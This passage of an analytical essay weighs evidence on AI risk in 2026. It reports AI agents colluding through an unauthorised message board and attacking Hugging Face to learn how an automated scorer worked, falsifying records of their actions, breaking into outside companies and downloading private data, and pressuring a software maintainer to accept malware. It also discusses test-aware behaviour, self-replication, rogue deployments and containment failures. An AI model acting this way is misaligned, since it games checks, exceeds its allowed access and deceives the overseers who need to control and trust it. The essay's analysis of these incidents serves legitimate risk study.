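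The comparison with fuzzers is strongest for large software companies, which have the staff to repair what the tools find, and weaker for their customers. A software company can use AI to find and fix a flaw in a day, but a hospital remains exposed until it installs the update. The hospital may first have to check that the update will not disrupt a scanner or a patient-record system, and a small agency may have no one to install it. The comparison is also limited because fuzzers find flaws but do not break into a network and move through it, which the models did in Zero Energy.

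Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are under-defended, and recall that attackers briefly had the upper hand in the early days of the internet, when even 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They want governments to pay for better defences and expect serious harm otherwise. They disagree with more worried observers largely about whether institutions will act in time.

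Open models, which attackers can run without safeguards, may soon match the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, open models will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI expects that open models may reach comparable cyber abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

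Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days and to take old systems offline if they cannot properly update or monitor them. He acknowledges that the advice is not new. If hospitals and utilities could not follow it before, a more urgent warning will probably not be enough unless they also get money and staff.

### Measuring the race to repair

Data on individual flaws could help settle the argument between Kapoor and Narayanan and their critics. For each flaw, researchers would record when somebody discovered it, when the software's maker released a repair, when attackers first exploited it and when each organisation installed the repair. An organisation's period of exposure is then

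exposure = date of its repair − date of first exploitation,

or zero if it made the repair first.

Measuring only how much faster attackers and defenders have become can be misleading. Suppose attackers used to exploit a typical flaw 30 days after its disclosure and organisations repaired it after 20, leaving ten days to spare. If AI lets attackers exploit the flaw after 3 days and organisations repair it after 5, defenders have become four times as fast but are now exposed for two days.

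An average repair time can hide the organisations most at risk. Suppose 90 out of 100 organisations repair a flaw within two days, while the other ten, all hospitals, take 60. The median repair time is two days, but if attackers start exploiting the flaw on day three, all ten hospitals are exposed for 57 days. Researchers would therefore need separate figures for hospitals, utilities and small agencies. They would also need to know how long services stayed down after successful attacks.

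AI would help defenders as well as attackers find flaws, so a rise in known flaws would not by itself mean that attackers were winning. That would depend on who found them first. If software makers increasingly found and repaired flaws before any attack, and the hospitals' exposure shrank, Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison with fuzzers would look sound. If attackers increasingly exploited flaws before anyone else knew of them, faster updates would help less, and hospitals would depend more on detecting intruders and keeping essential equipment running without the network.

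## Could people lose control of AI systems within the period?

In the real cyberattacks described so far, people chose the targets. But during 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack, mostly while their developers were testing them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called such cases "significant loss of control events". Whether he is right depends partly on how much control people must lose for an event to count.

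### Degrees of loss of control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of loss of control. Some definitions require that people have no clear way to regain control, while a bill in the US Senate would count an AI system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended.

Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from the research literature on scales of severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They used this to derive three degrees of loss of control.

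| Degree | Harm | Can people stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, too little to count as a national event | Yes, fairly easily |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent, such as human extinction | No |

The middle category is wide enough to include both a $100 billion cyberattack and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, provided people eventually stopped it. Stix and colleagues also used economic impact as a stand-in for both scales, so they did not measure persistence separately. Judging by the damage disclosed so far, all the known cases from 2026 were deviations.

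### What a lasting loss of control requires

An AI system would need the ability to operate without its developers' help, a tendency to act against their instructions, and an opportunity to do so. It would also have to persist once people tried to stop it. The overall probability is a product:

P(lasting loss) = P(ability) × P(tendency) × P(opportunity) × P(persistence),

where each factor assumes that the earlier conditions hold. With invented values of 50%, 20%, 30% and 5%, the result is 0.15%. But a more capable system might also find openings that its developers had overlooked and be harder to remove. If greater capability tripled the last two factors, the result would be 1.35%, nine times as high.

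METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed similar requirements for the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally during those months. It examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust. It expected robustness to increase substantially in the following months.

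The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which few outsiders get. In return, they could redact private information or withdraw without a public announcement. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR's conclusion is therefore well informed, but the process was not designed to hold the companies accountable.

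### Ability to self-replicate

An AI system that could copy itself onto other computers and keep running there would be much harder to shut down. AISI tests models on abilities that such self-replication would require. In controlled settings, success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

As in AISI's simulated attacks, gains on separate steps multiply over the whole process. If self-replication took four independent steps, a model that succeeded at each step 5% of the time would complete all four about once in 160,000 attempts. Raising its success rate to 60% per step would increase that to about once in eight attempts (0.6⁴ = 0.13).

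Outside a test, the system would also need computers with suitable chips, and their owners might notice and disconnect it. A closed model would first have to obtain its own weights, which its developer tries to protect, whereas an open model's weights are already available to download.

### Tendency, and the trouble with testing it

It is easier to test what a model can do than what it tends to do, because a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this had become more common. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls behaviour that undermines control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". For example, a model might understate its dangerous abilities or conceal that its goals differ from those its developers intended.

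Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Its developers will see violations in only 0.2% of tests. If the next model recognises 99% of tests, they will see violations in 0.02%. The new model will look ten times safer even if its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for its Astra models and its "High" rating for AI self-improvement describe what models can do, not how often they will disobey. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 has a section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Outside scrutiny of that section was limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic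 made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Some staff describe the risk more bluntly than the formal ratings do. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Hindustan Times. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be about 3% by the end of 2029, though he may place most of it later. That 3% would be about three times the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast, which assumes rapid AI progress and gives a less extreme catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030.

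### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case began in early July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some exercises were accidentally impossible, and agents assigned these began looking for ways to cheat.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents made contact through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked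 mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to evade.

Most worryingly, the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the assigned task, but joined anyway to advance the shared effort to cheat and to help their "peers". At least 20% of the agents studied showed interest in falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7% did so in small trials. In every case the investigators saw, their reasoning for this was about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

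Early accounts made the agent's behavior sound more innocent. In July, a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be true of its aim, but later evidence indicates that many agents identified the attack as out of bounds and continued.

If the "tens of thousands" of agents OpenAI launched means at least 20,000, then at most 3.5% of them took part in the attack. But most of the others may never have found the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. The low overall figure may therefore reflect lack of opportunity more than reluctance to break rules.

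The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records. They could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Their remit did not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are the two questions that matter most for the future.

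### Other cases in 2026

Other companies soon disclosed their own cases, some from before July. The table draws on Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Hindustan Times and Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026).

| Developer | What the AI did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Hacked three companies during a security test in May | Google disclosed the cases in September, after a newspaper's inquiry |
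| OpenAI | Entered an Australian government portal for health statistics in June | The government said the agent had not accessed personal information |
| OpenAI | Made a purchase in June with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found | OpenAI identified the case in September |
| OpenAI | Downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data in June, after a government site blocked its request | An automated checker did not consistently flag the behaviour |
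| Anthropic | Entered a real business whose name resembled that of a fictional target | The model downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Anthropic | Sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder in July | The police website marked it as spam |
| Meta | Hacked another company after a setup error gave it internet access | Meta disclosed the case in August |

Anthropic found its first three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. This rate is a poor measure of how prone models are to break in, because a model without an internet connection could not have broken into a real company. A rate this low is also not reassuring when use is heavy, since ten million runs at that rate would produce more than 200 break-ins.

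Attribution is uncertain in some cases. The research lab Transluce reported failed attempts to hack Canada's national archives in May and June. The activity resembled that of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently link it to the company. The Canadian government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

In a test, AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network. The model went outside the simulation and used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to accept malware. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people did not reliably stop it. AISI recorded 19 such attempts at manipulation, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to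 behave this way.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Companies and journalists were searching much harder for incidents after the Hugging Face attack, so the count is weak evidence that such behaviour had become more common.

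### Did people regain control?

Activity in the Hugging Face attack fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons investigators could not determine. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. Agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after that, and IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected unusual activity only on 19 July. Russell says agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its services or customers' data.

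In June, a model asked to find public information entered an organisation's internal system and changed it. The model still had access after its changes were reversed. It also downloaded 147,451 rows of private data without telling the people evaluating it. According to Financiarul, OpenAI later published four cases from June together, and had discovered three of them only in August or September.

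In these accounts, people were slow to notice what agents were doing, but they did not spend weeks trying and failing to shut the agents down. That fits METR's judgement that agents could not yet make a rogue deployment highly robust. Slow detection is still dangerous, because a system that could replicate itself would have the weeks before anyone noticed to spread.

Dario Amodei expects persistence to improve quickly. In September he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting "botnet", a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be both a bounded loss of control and a major harm event. He said only that it "could" happen, so a 2027 without such an attack would not refute him. But METR's next assessment could test whether agents are approaching that level of robustness.

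### Early signs or failures of containment?

People who see the cases as early signs of the feared behaviour emphasise that, once the agents had an opening, they cooperated against their instructions, falsified records and continued after their own reasoning had identified the problem. One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". The behaviour also appeared outside hacking exercises, in the hospital data and cryptocurrency wallet cases.

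The long-standing fear about advanced AI is that a system might gain access and avoid oversight in pursuit of something trivial, because both are useful for almost any goal. The system would not need to desire power. The July attack, in which the agents were pursuing only a good score, fits that prediction well.

Others see failures of containment that ordinary security could have prevented. OpenAI had tested its agents with reduced safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that the agents were escaping their test environments. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May and describes an outage they caused in early July. The same outside contractor, Irregular, ran the tests in the Google and Meta cases, and its spokesperson linked Meta's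 case to a setup problem that Anthropic had already disclosed, so these companies' cases were not independent failures. While the July attack was taking place, Bengio and colleagues judged in the Singapore Consensus that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

The setting may also have encouraged the behaviour. Developers had told many of these models to break into computers, and in one Anthropic case the model apparently confused a real business with its assigned target. Moody (2026) objects in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that calling software "rogue" treats it like a person and obscures the real issues. The word still appeared in the title of a US Senate hearing on 30 September, where METR's president stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

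The containment reading explains how the agents reached outside systems, since a setup error can connect a model to a real company, but it does not explain why a model would continue after recognising the mistake. The early-signs reading is also incomplete, because behaviour in artificial hacking contests may not predict behaviour in ordinary work. Both readings can be partly right, because better security would remove opportunities without changing a model's tendency to take them.

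Weak containment may strengthen the tendency to cheat. According to Financiarul, Yoshua Bengio suggested in September that OpenAI's training had rewarded successful cheating. If a scorer doesn't detect the cheating, the agent gets credit, and training then makes it more likely to cheat again. In the hospital case, the automated checker marked some of the improperly obtained answers as correct. In October, a model that was supposed to check results tried to upload fraudulent reports about them.

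If Bengio is right, developers can reduce the tendency by catching more cheating during training, but they would have to catch it reliably. An agent that cheats in 10% of attempts and goes undetected in half of those still gets credit for cheating in 5% of attempts. METR has called for independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether developers' remedies address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

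Not every case fits this explanation. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company thought this might be a side effect of safety training that teaches models to resist hidden malicious instructions, but it was not sure.

### Can people keep control without perfect alignment?

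Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. On this view, alignment is only one protection among several. For example, after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added circuit breakers. These halt trading when prices move too far, whether or not the trading software is aligned.

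Stix and colleagues similarly advise organisations to give an AI system only the permissions it needs and to consider everything it could do with each tool. A hospital scheduling agent without access to prescriptions cannot change them unless it first gets past another control. Slow adoption also helps, because it gives hospitals and regulators time to set such limits. Hindustan Times cites reports that several American banks are already restricting what their agents can access and reviewing how to stop them.

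One reply is that these limits have to work against the systems they are meant to contain. OpenAI had isolated its agents, but they got out through a flaw the company did not know about. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, as the Singapore Consensus notes, so the supervisor may have the same faults as the system it monitors. Slow adoption by hospitals offers no protection inside AI companies, where the most capable models run first and most of the 2026 cases began.

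Stix and colleagues add that competition will push organisations to give AI more access, until a single failure could cause a loss of control. They think the risk would remain even if researchers solved alignment, because aligned software can still malfunction. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control depends on more than alignment, but not their confidence that people will keep control.

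A deeper disagreement is about how powerful AI can become. Russell asks how people could "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves". Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise because they consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. Until 2029, the dispute is mostly about less powerful systems, and the most urgent test is whether AI companies can contain their own agents and notice an escape within hours instead of weeks.

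## Why do quiet years prove so little?

None of the AI-related attacks and escapes of 2026 described so far reached the threshold for a major harm event. If the next three years are similar, they will be weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, although many people will draw that conclusion and may be right. A disaster with a small annual probability usually doesn't happen in any particular five years, and people who take a warning seriously may prevent the disaster it describes.

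### What five quiet years can show

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. It determines how far the observation should change someone's beliefs:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey gives two annual risks of a large human-caused epidemic, 0.3% and 1.5%. Suppose someone thinks each is equally likely to be the true risk. The chance of five years without such an epidemic is 98.5% (0.997⁵) at the lower risk and 92.7% (0.985⁵) at the higher one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.06 in favour of the lower risk, so five quiet years reduce this person's belief in the higher risk only from 50% to 48.5%.

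| Observation | Probability if the risk is 0.3% a year | Probability if the risk is 1.5% a year | Belief in the higher risk, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 quiet years | 98.5% | 92.7% | 48.5% |
| 20 quiet years | 94.2% | 73.9% | 44.0% |
| 190 quiet years | 56.5% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| An epidemic in one given year | 0.3% | 1.5% | 83.3% |

If the rates are constant, it would take about 190 quiet years to reach a likelihood ratio of ten in favour of the lower risk. One year with an epidemic favours the higher risk by five to one, and it would take about 133 quiet years to offset that.

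Five quiet years would lower this person's overall estimate of the annual risk from 0.90% to 0.88%. By comparison, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed cut their median estimate of a similar risk from 0.3% to 0.2% in response to the eight-week laboratory trial of 2025. Their forecasts also moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's answers.

Quiet years are much better evidence against forecasts that a disaster is likely. If one person puts the chance of a disaster at 50% each year and another puts it at 5%, three quiet years have a probability of 12.5% under the first forecast and 85.7% under the second, a ratio of almost seven. A quiet period up to 2029 would therefore count heavily against a forecast that a disaster was nearly certain by then, but would hardly affect a forecast of 1% for the whole period.

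### Upper limits on the risk

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk of an event that has not occurred in n independent trials. If every trial carries the same risk, the limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence. It is the risk p at which there would be only a 5% chance of n trials without the event, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is close to 3/n when n is large.

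For five clean years, the exact limit is 45%. The rule gives 60%, but it is inaccurate for so few trials. Five clean years therefore cannot rule out even a 40% annual risk at this standard. Lowering the limit to 1.5% would take about 200 clean years, and lowering it to 0.3% would take about 1,000.

An upper limit shows that a risk is below some value, but the risk could still be zero. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes this point about physicists who tried to show that certain experiments would not destroy the Earth. Their evidence was that natural versions of the experiments had not caused a catastrophe. Treating the 45% limit as a reason to expect a disaster is as large a mistake as treating five quiet years as proof of safety.

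The rule of three also assumes that every year carries the same risk, which is unlikely while AI is changing so fast. Suppose the annual risk of a disaster starts at 0.1% in 2025 and doubles every year, reaching 1.6% in 2029. The chance of five years without a disaster would be 96.9%, yet the risk in 2030 alone would be 3.2%, slightly more than in the previous five years combined. The quiet years would mostly be evidence about weaker models. The risk could also fall if defences improve faster than attacks, and then a past disaster would be a poor guide to the present risk.

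A quiet record is even less informative about disasters that would kill everyone. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers can only exist in places that have escaped destruction, so anyone who looks back will find a quiet record whether the risk was high or low. On this argument, the likelihood ratio is 1. To avoid the problem, they used the ages of planets to estimate that natural disasters of this kind strike less than once in a billion years. That limit doesn't cover dangers that people create. This survival bias hardly affects the record of major harm events, since an event that kills 50 people leaves many witnesses.

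Research can sometimes settle a question that waiting cannot. In *AI as Normal Technology*, on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an asteroid that astronomers thought in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. Counting the years without an impact would have been useless. They contrast this with nuclear war, where a 10% forecast mostly reflects uncertainty about events nobody can foresee, which more observation probably won't resolve.

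Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is like the asteroid, because the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. If they are right, studying how AI systems behave will be far more useful than counting years without a catastrophe.

### Near misses as a substitute

Researchers can also count near misses, which happen more often than disasters. Aviation investigators do this with aircraft that nearly collide. A near miss with AI might be an agent that breaks into an outside company's systems before its developer stops it, or an attack on a hospital that staff notice in time. The annual risk of a disaster from such events is then roughly

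risk = number of near misses per year × chance that one becomes a disaster.

A change in the first factor, the rate of near misses, can be detectable within a year. If there are 20 near misses in a typical year, chance alone usually moves the count by only four or five (the square root of 20 is about 4.5), so a rise to 40 would be hard to attribute to chance.

The share of near misses that become disasters is much harder to measure than the number of near misses. If one in 1,000 becomes a disaster, 20 near misses a year imply an annual risk of 2%. If one in 10,000 does, the risk is 0.2%. Researchers would need to observe disasters to measure this share, so the original uncertainty remains. People can also interpret the same case in opposite ways. The attack on French blood refrigerators, for example, was evidence both that attackers could reach essential equipment and that ordinary vigilance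 could prevent serious harm.

Incident counts also depend on how hard people look, which may explain the rise in reported AI incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues find that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to tell how well current safety practices reduce risk. A law requiring incident reports could make the counts more consistent, but they would probably rise in its first years even if nothing else had changed.

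Some disasters may happen without any near misses beforehand. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that there may be nothing in the past that predicts a single fatal event. For example, a group that secretly prepared a pathogen might not appear in any count of near misses before releasing it.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

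Forecasts about AI can affect their own outcome more easily than forecasts of an asteroid impact can, because their readers include the people who build, fund and regulate the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares them with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip makers began using it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of rapid AI progress can similarly attract money and talent that make progress faster.

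A forecast of disaster may persuade companies to add safeguards and governments to pass laws. If those measures prevent the disaster, the forecast will look wrong because people acted on it.

The best-known dispute of this kind is about the year 2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, power grids and transport. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others thought the threat had been exaggerated.

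Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy, which had prepared much less but also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from corrections that suppliers had made for customers elsewhere. Engineers had better evidence from setting computers' clocks forward and watching what failed. These tests showed that particular programs needed repair, but not how far the failures would have spread through the economy or how quickly staff would have fixed them in January. Both sides could therefore accept the tests and still disagree about whether there would have been a disaster.

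### The restricted releases and pauses of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic took several steps that could make later forecasts of harm look wrong. It at first withheld its Mythos model from the public. According to Just Security, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave organisations that run critical infrastructure a head start over attackers. On 9 June, Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, which used the same underlying model with extra safeguards, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. If a question appeared to concern a risky topic in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

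The American government changed its policy on access to AI models twice in June. Early in the month, the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, it banned worldwide access to Mythos and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model because it feared cyberattacks, as Lawfare recounts. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month.

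Developers also interrupted their own work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, after an agent evaded limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause that covered training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

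An absence of major AI-enabled cyberattacks during the June restrictions would not show that the restrictions had prevented one. Even if the risk without them had been 5% a year, the chance of an attack in any three weeks would have been only about 0.3%. The restrictions were also incomplete. Just Security cites reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos before the public release.

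Restricting a model to trusted organisations may postpone harm without preventing it. Hospitals that repair their software during the restriction may be protected permanently, but once a comparable open model appears, attackers can exploit any flaws left unrepaired. A safe period during the restriction is therefore poor evidence about the period after it.

### What would it take to credit a response?

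To credit a safeguard with preventing harm, investigators have to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose Fable 5's safeguards divert 1,000 requests for help with hacking to the older model, and 1% come from people planning an attack. If eight of those ten attackers get equally good help from another model, the safeguards have hindered only two. If each of those two would otherwise have had a 5% chance of success, the safeguards have prevented an average of 0.1 successful attacks. A company that announced 1,000 "blocked attacks" would be overstating the effect 10,000-fold. These numbers are invented, but investigators would need real values for each of them.

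Researchers can estimate some of the values by making comparisons. They could give teams of professional testers the model with and without its safeguards and see how many complete a simulated attack. They could also compare how quickly Project Glasswing's partners and similar organisations outside it repaired their systems, though the partners may have had better security to begin with. For a training pause, it would be most useful to compare how often agents tried to escape before the pause and after training resumed, under the same monitoring. A drop would be evidence that the new safeguards had worked. A lack of escapes during the pause would not be, because the agents were switched off.

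Even a very effective response might not show up in the record of disasters. In one scenario in the biosecurity survey, experts expected safeguards to cut the annual risk of a large epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. Five quiet years would then have a probability of 98.0% with the safeguards and 93.9% without them, which is a ratio of only 1.04. It would take almost 270 quiet years in a row before such a run was ten times as likely with the safeguards as without them. Yet if a large epidemic killed 100,000 people, the safeguards would save an average of 850 lives a year (0.0085 × 100,000). A government would forgo that benefit if it waited for the death toll to prove that the safeguards worked.

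Supporters of a useless policy could use the same reasoning to claim credit for every year without a disaster. Supporters of any policy should therefore say in advance which measurable change they expect, such as fewer successful test attacks or faster repairs.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve from month to month, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may adopt ineffective rules that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

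Early rules can fail by becoming outdated. Some apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by letting it use more computation when it answers, which the threshold does not count, so a model below the threshold could become as capable as one above it. But major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, so a government that begins only after a disaster may be regulating systems that developers have already replaced.

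The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested that early warning systems might ease the dilemma. Some commit a company or government in advance to a particular step if tests reveal a particular danger. Others require the developer to provide evidence of safety before release. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing risks as their models improve. Such plans reduce the delay between evidence and action, but they depend on tests that can detect the danger. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence of how well the plans work in practice.

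*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also addresses the dilemma by seeking "evidence-based AI policy", a phrase that worries some researchers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is irreplaceable but argues that demanding too much of it leads governments to neglect certain risks. It notes that similar language helped delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985, and protected those industries.

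The comparison is imperfect because researchers could study the many people smoking had already harmed, while an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims to study. But this difference strengthens Casper and colleagues' proposal that the first rules should produce evidence. They list 15 goals for regulation that would help people identify and study risks, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more. Such rules can be worth having even if the danger turns out to be small, because they would help to show that it is small.

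*The Precautionary Principle* offers a more radical answer for risks of ruin, meaning harm so great that recovery is impossible. People usually learn from disasters after they happen, but they can't do that after ruin. This is a good argument against waiting for direct evidence of extinction, but it doesn't establish how probable the danger must be before a government acts. If any non-zero probability of infinite harm were enough, a government would have to ban almost every new technology. It might also have to reject those bans, since they could prevent a discovery that would save humanity. The argument is much weaker for fraud or a temporary power cut, from which societies can recover and learn.

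### Should governments restrict AI or prepare for its misuse?

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but asks what would follow if it were wrong. He accepts that new technologies normally go through a dangerous period before regulation catches up, as meatpacking and coal mining did. But he worries that AI, unlike cars, could improve itself and quickly develop abilities that strain the economy, the law and government.

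The history of coal mining is reassuring only if society can survive the accidents it learns from. A mine explosion is terrible for one town, and regulators can use what they learn from it to protect other towns, but an engineered epidemic might spread across the world before anyone could learn from it.

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan read him as supporting "extraordinary" government action, such as preventing companies from selling models that are too dangerous. They note that he doesn't specify the measures he wants. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harm that hasn't occurred, burdens companies not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They don't rule out such action, but they want stronger justification for it.

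Kapoor and Narayanan's practical objection is that restrictions on AI would be hard to maintain. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but controlling their spread has still taken decades of diplomacy and even military force. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and open models trail the best closed ones by months. To enforce a ban on dangerous capabilities, governments might therefore have to license each new model and restrict open ones. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that these powers would keep growing as AI improved and then extend to later technologies.

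They also recall earlier attempts to restrict information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back these rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The encryption case shows that restrictions can threaten valuable uses, but it is weaker evidence about models that can carry out attacks themselves, because encryption mainly protects its users.

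Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They propose using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, paying experts to report flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI, so they would be useful even if the most worrying forecasts proved wrong. Restricting model releases relies on a single point of control, which could fail suddenly if a technical advance made powerful models cheap to train. A society that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more.

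The weakness of their proposal is that it requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities to make changes. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this and that its efforts so far have been underwhelming. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more quickly. Quiet years make the problem worse, because it is hard to get funding to protect against something that has never happened.

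The two approaches can also be combined. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that limits on access might help in the short run. Thompson's concern about sudden dangers is a reason to want that time. Whether it justifies withholding a useful model depends on how much hospitals and utilities can repair in a few months.

The approaches are harder to reconcile if AI might escape human control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concentrating powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence but would worsen the risks they consider more likely, such as abuse of power. Making AI widely available would reduce those risks but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They conclude that compromise is unlikely to work in such cases, though greater transparency would help under either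 view.

Waiting for a disaster to settle the debate could produce worse policy than either side wants. Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, written after Mythos arrived, warns that officials who had denied the danger might panic and overreact. Similarly, Kapoor and Narayanan expect that if governments don't invest in resilience while they have time, they may later feel forced to impose restrictions that cost more and protect people less.

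## Which evidence would tell the outcomes apart?

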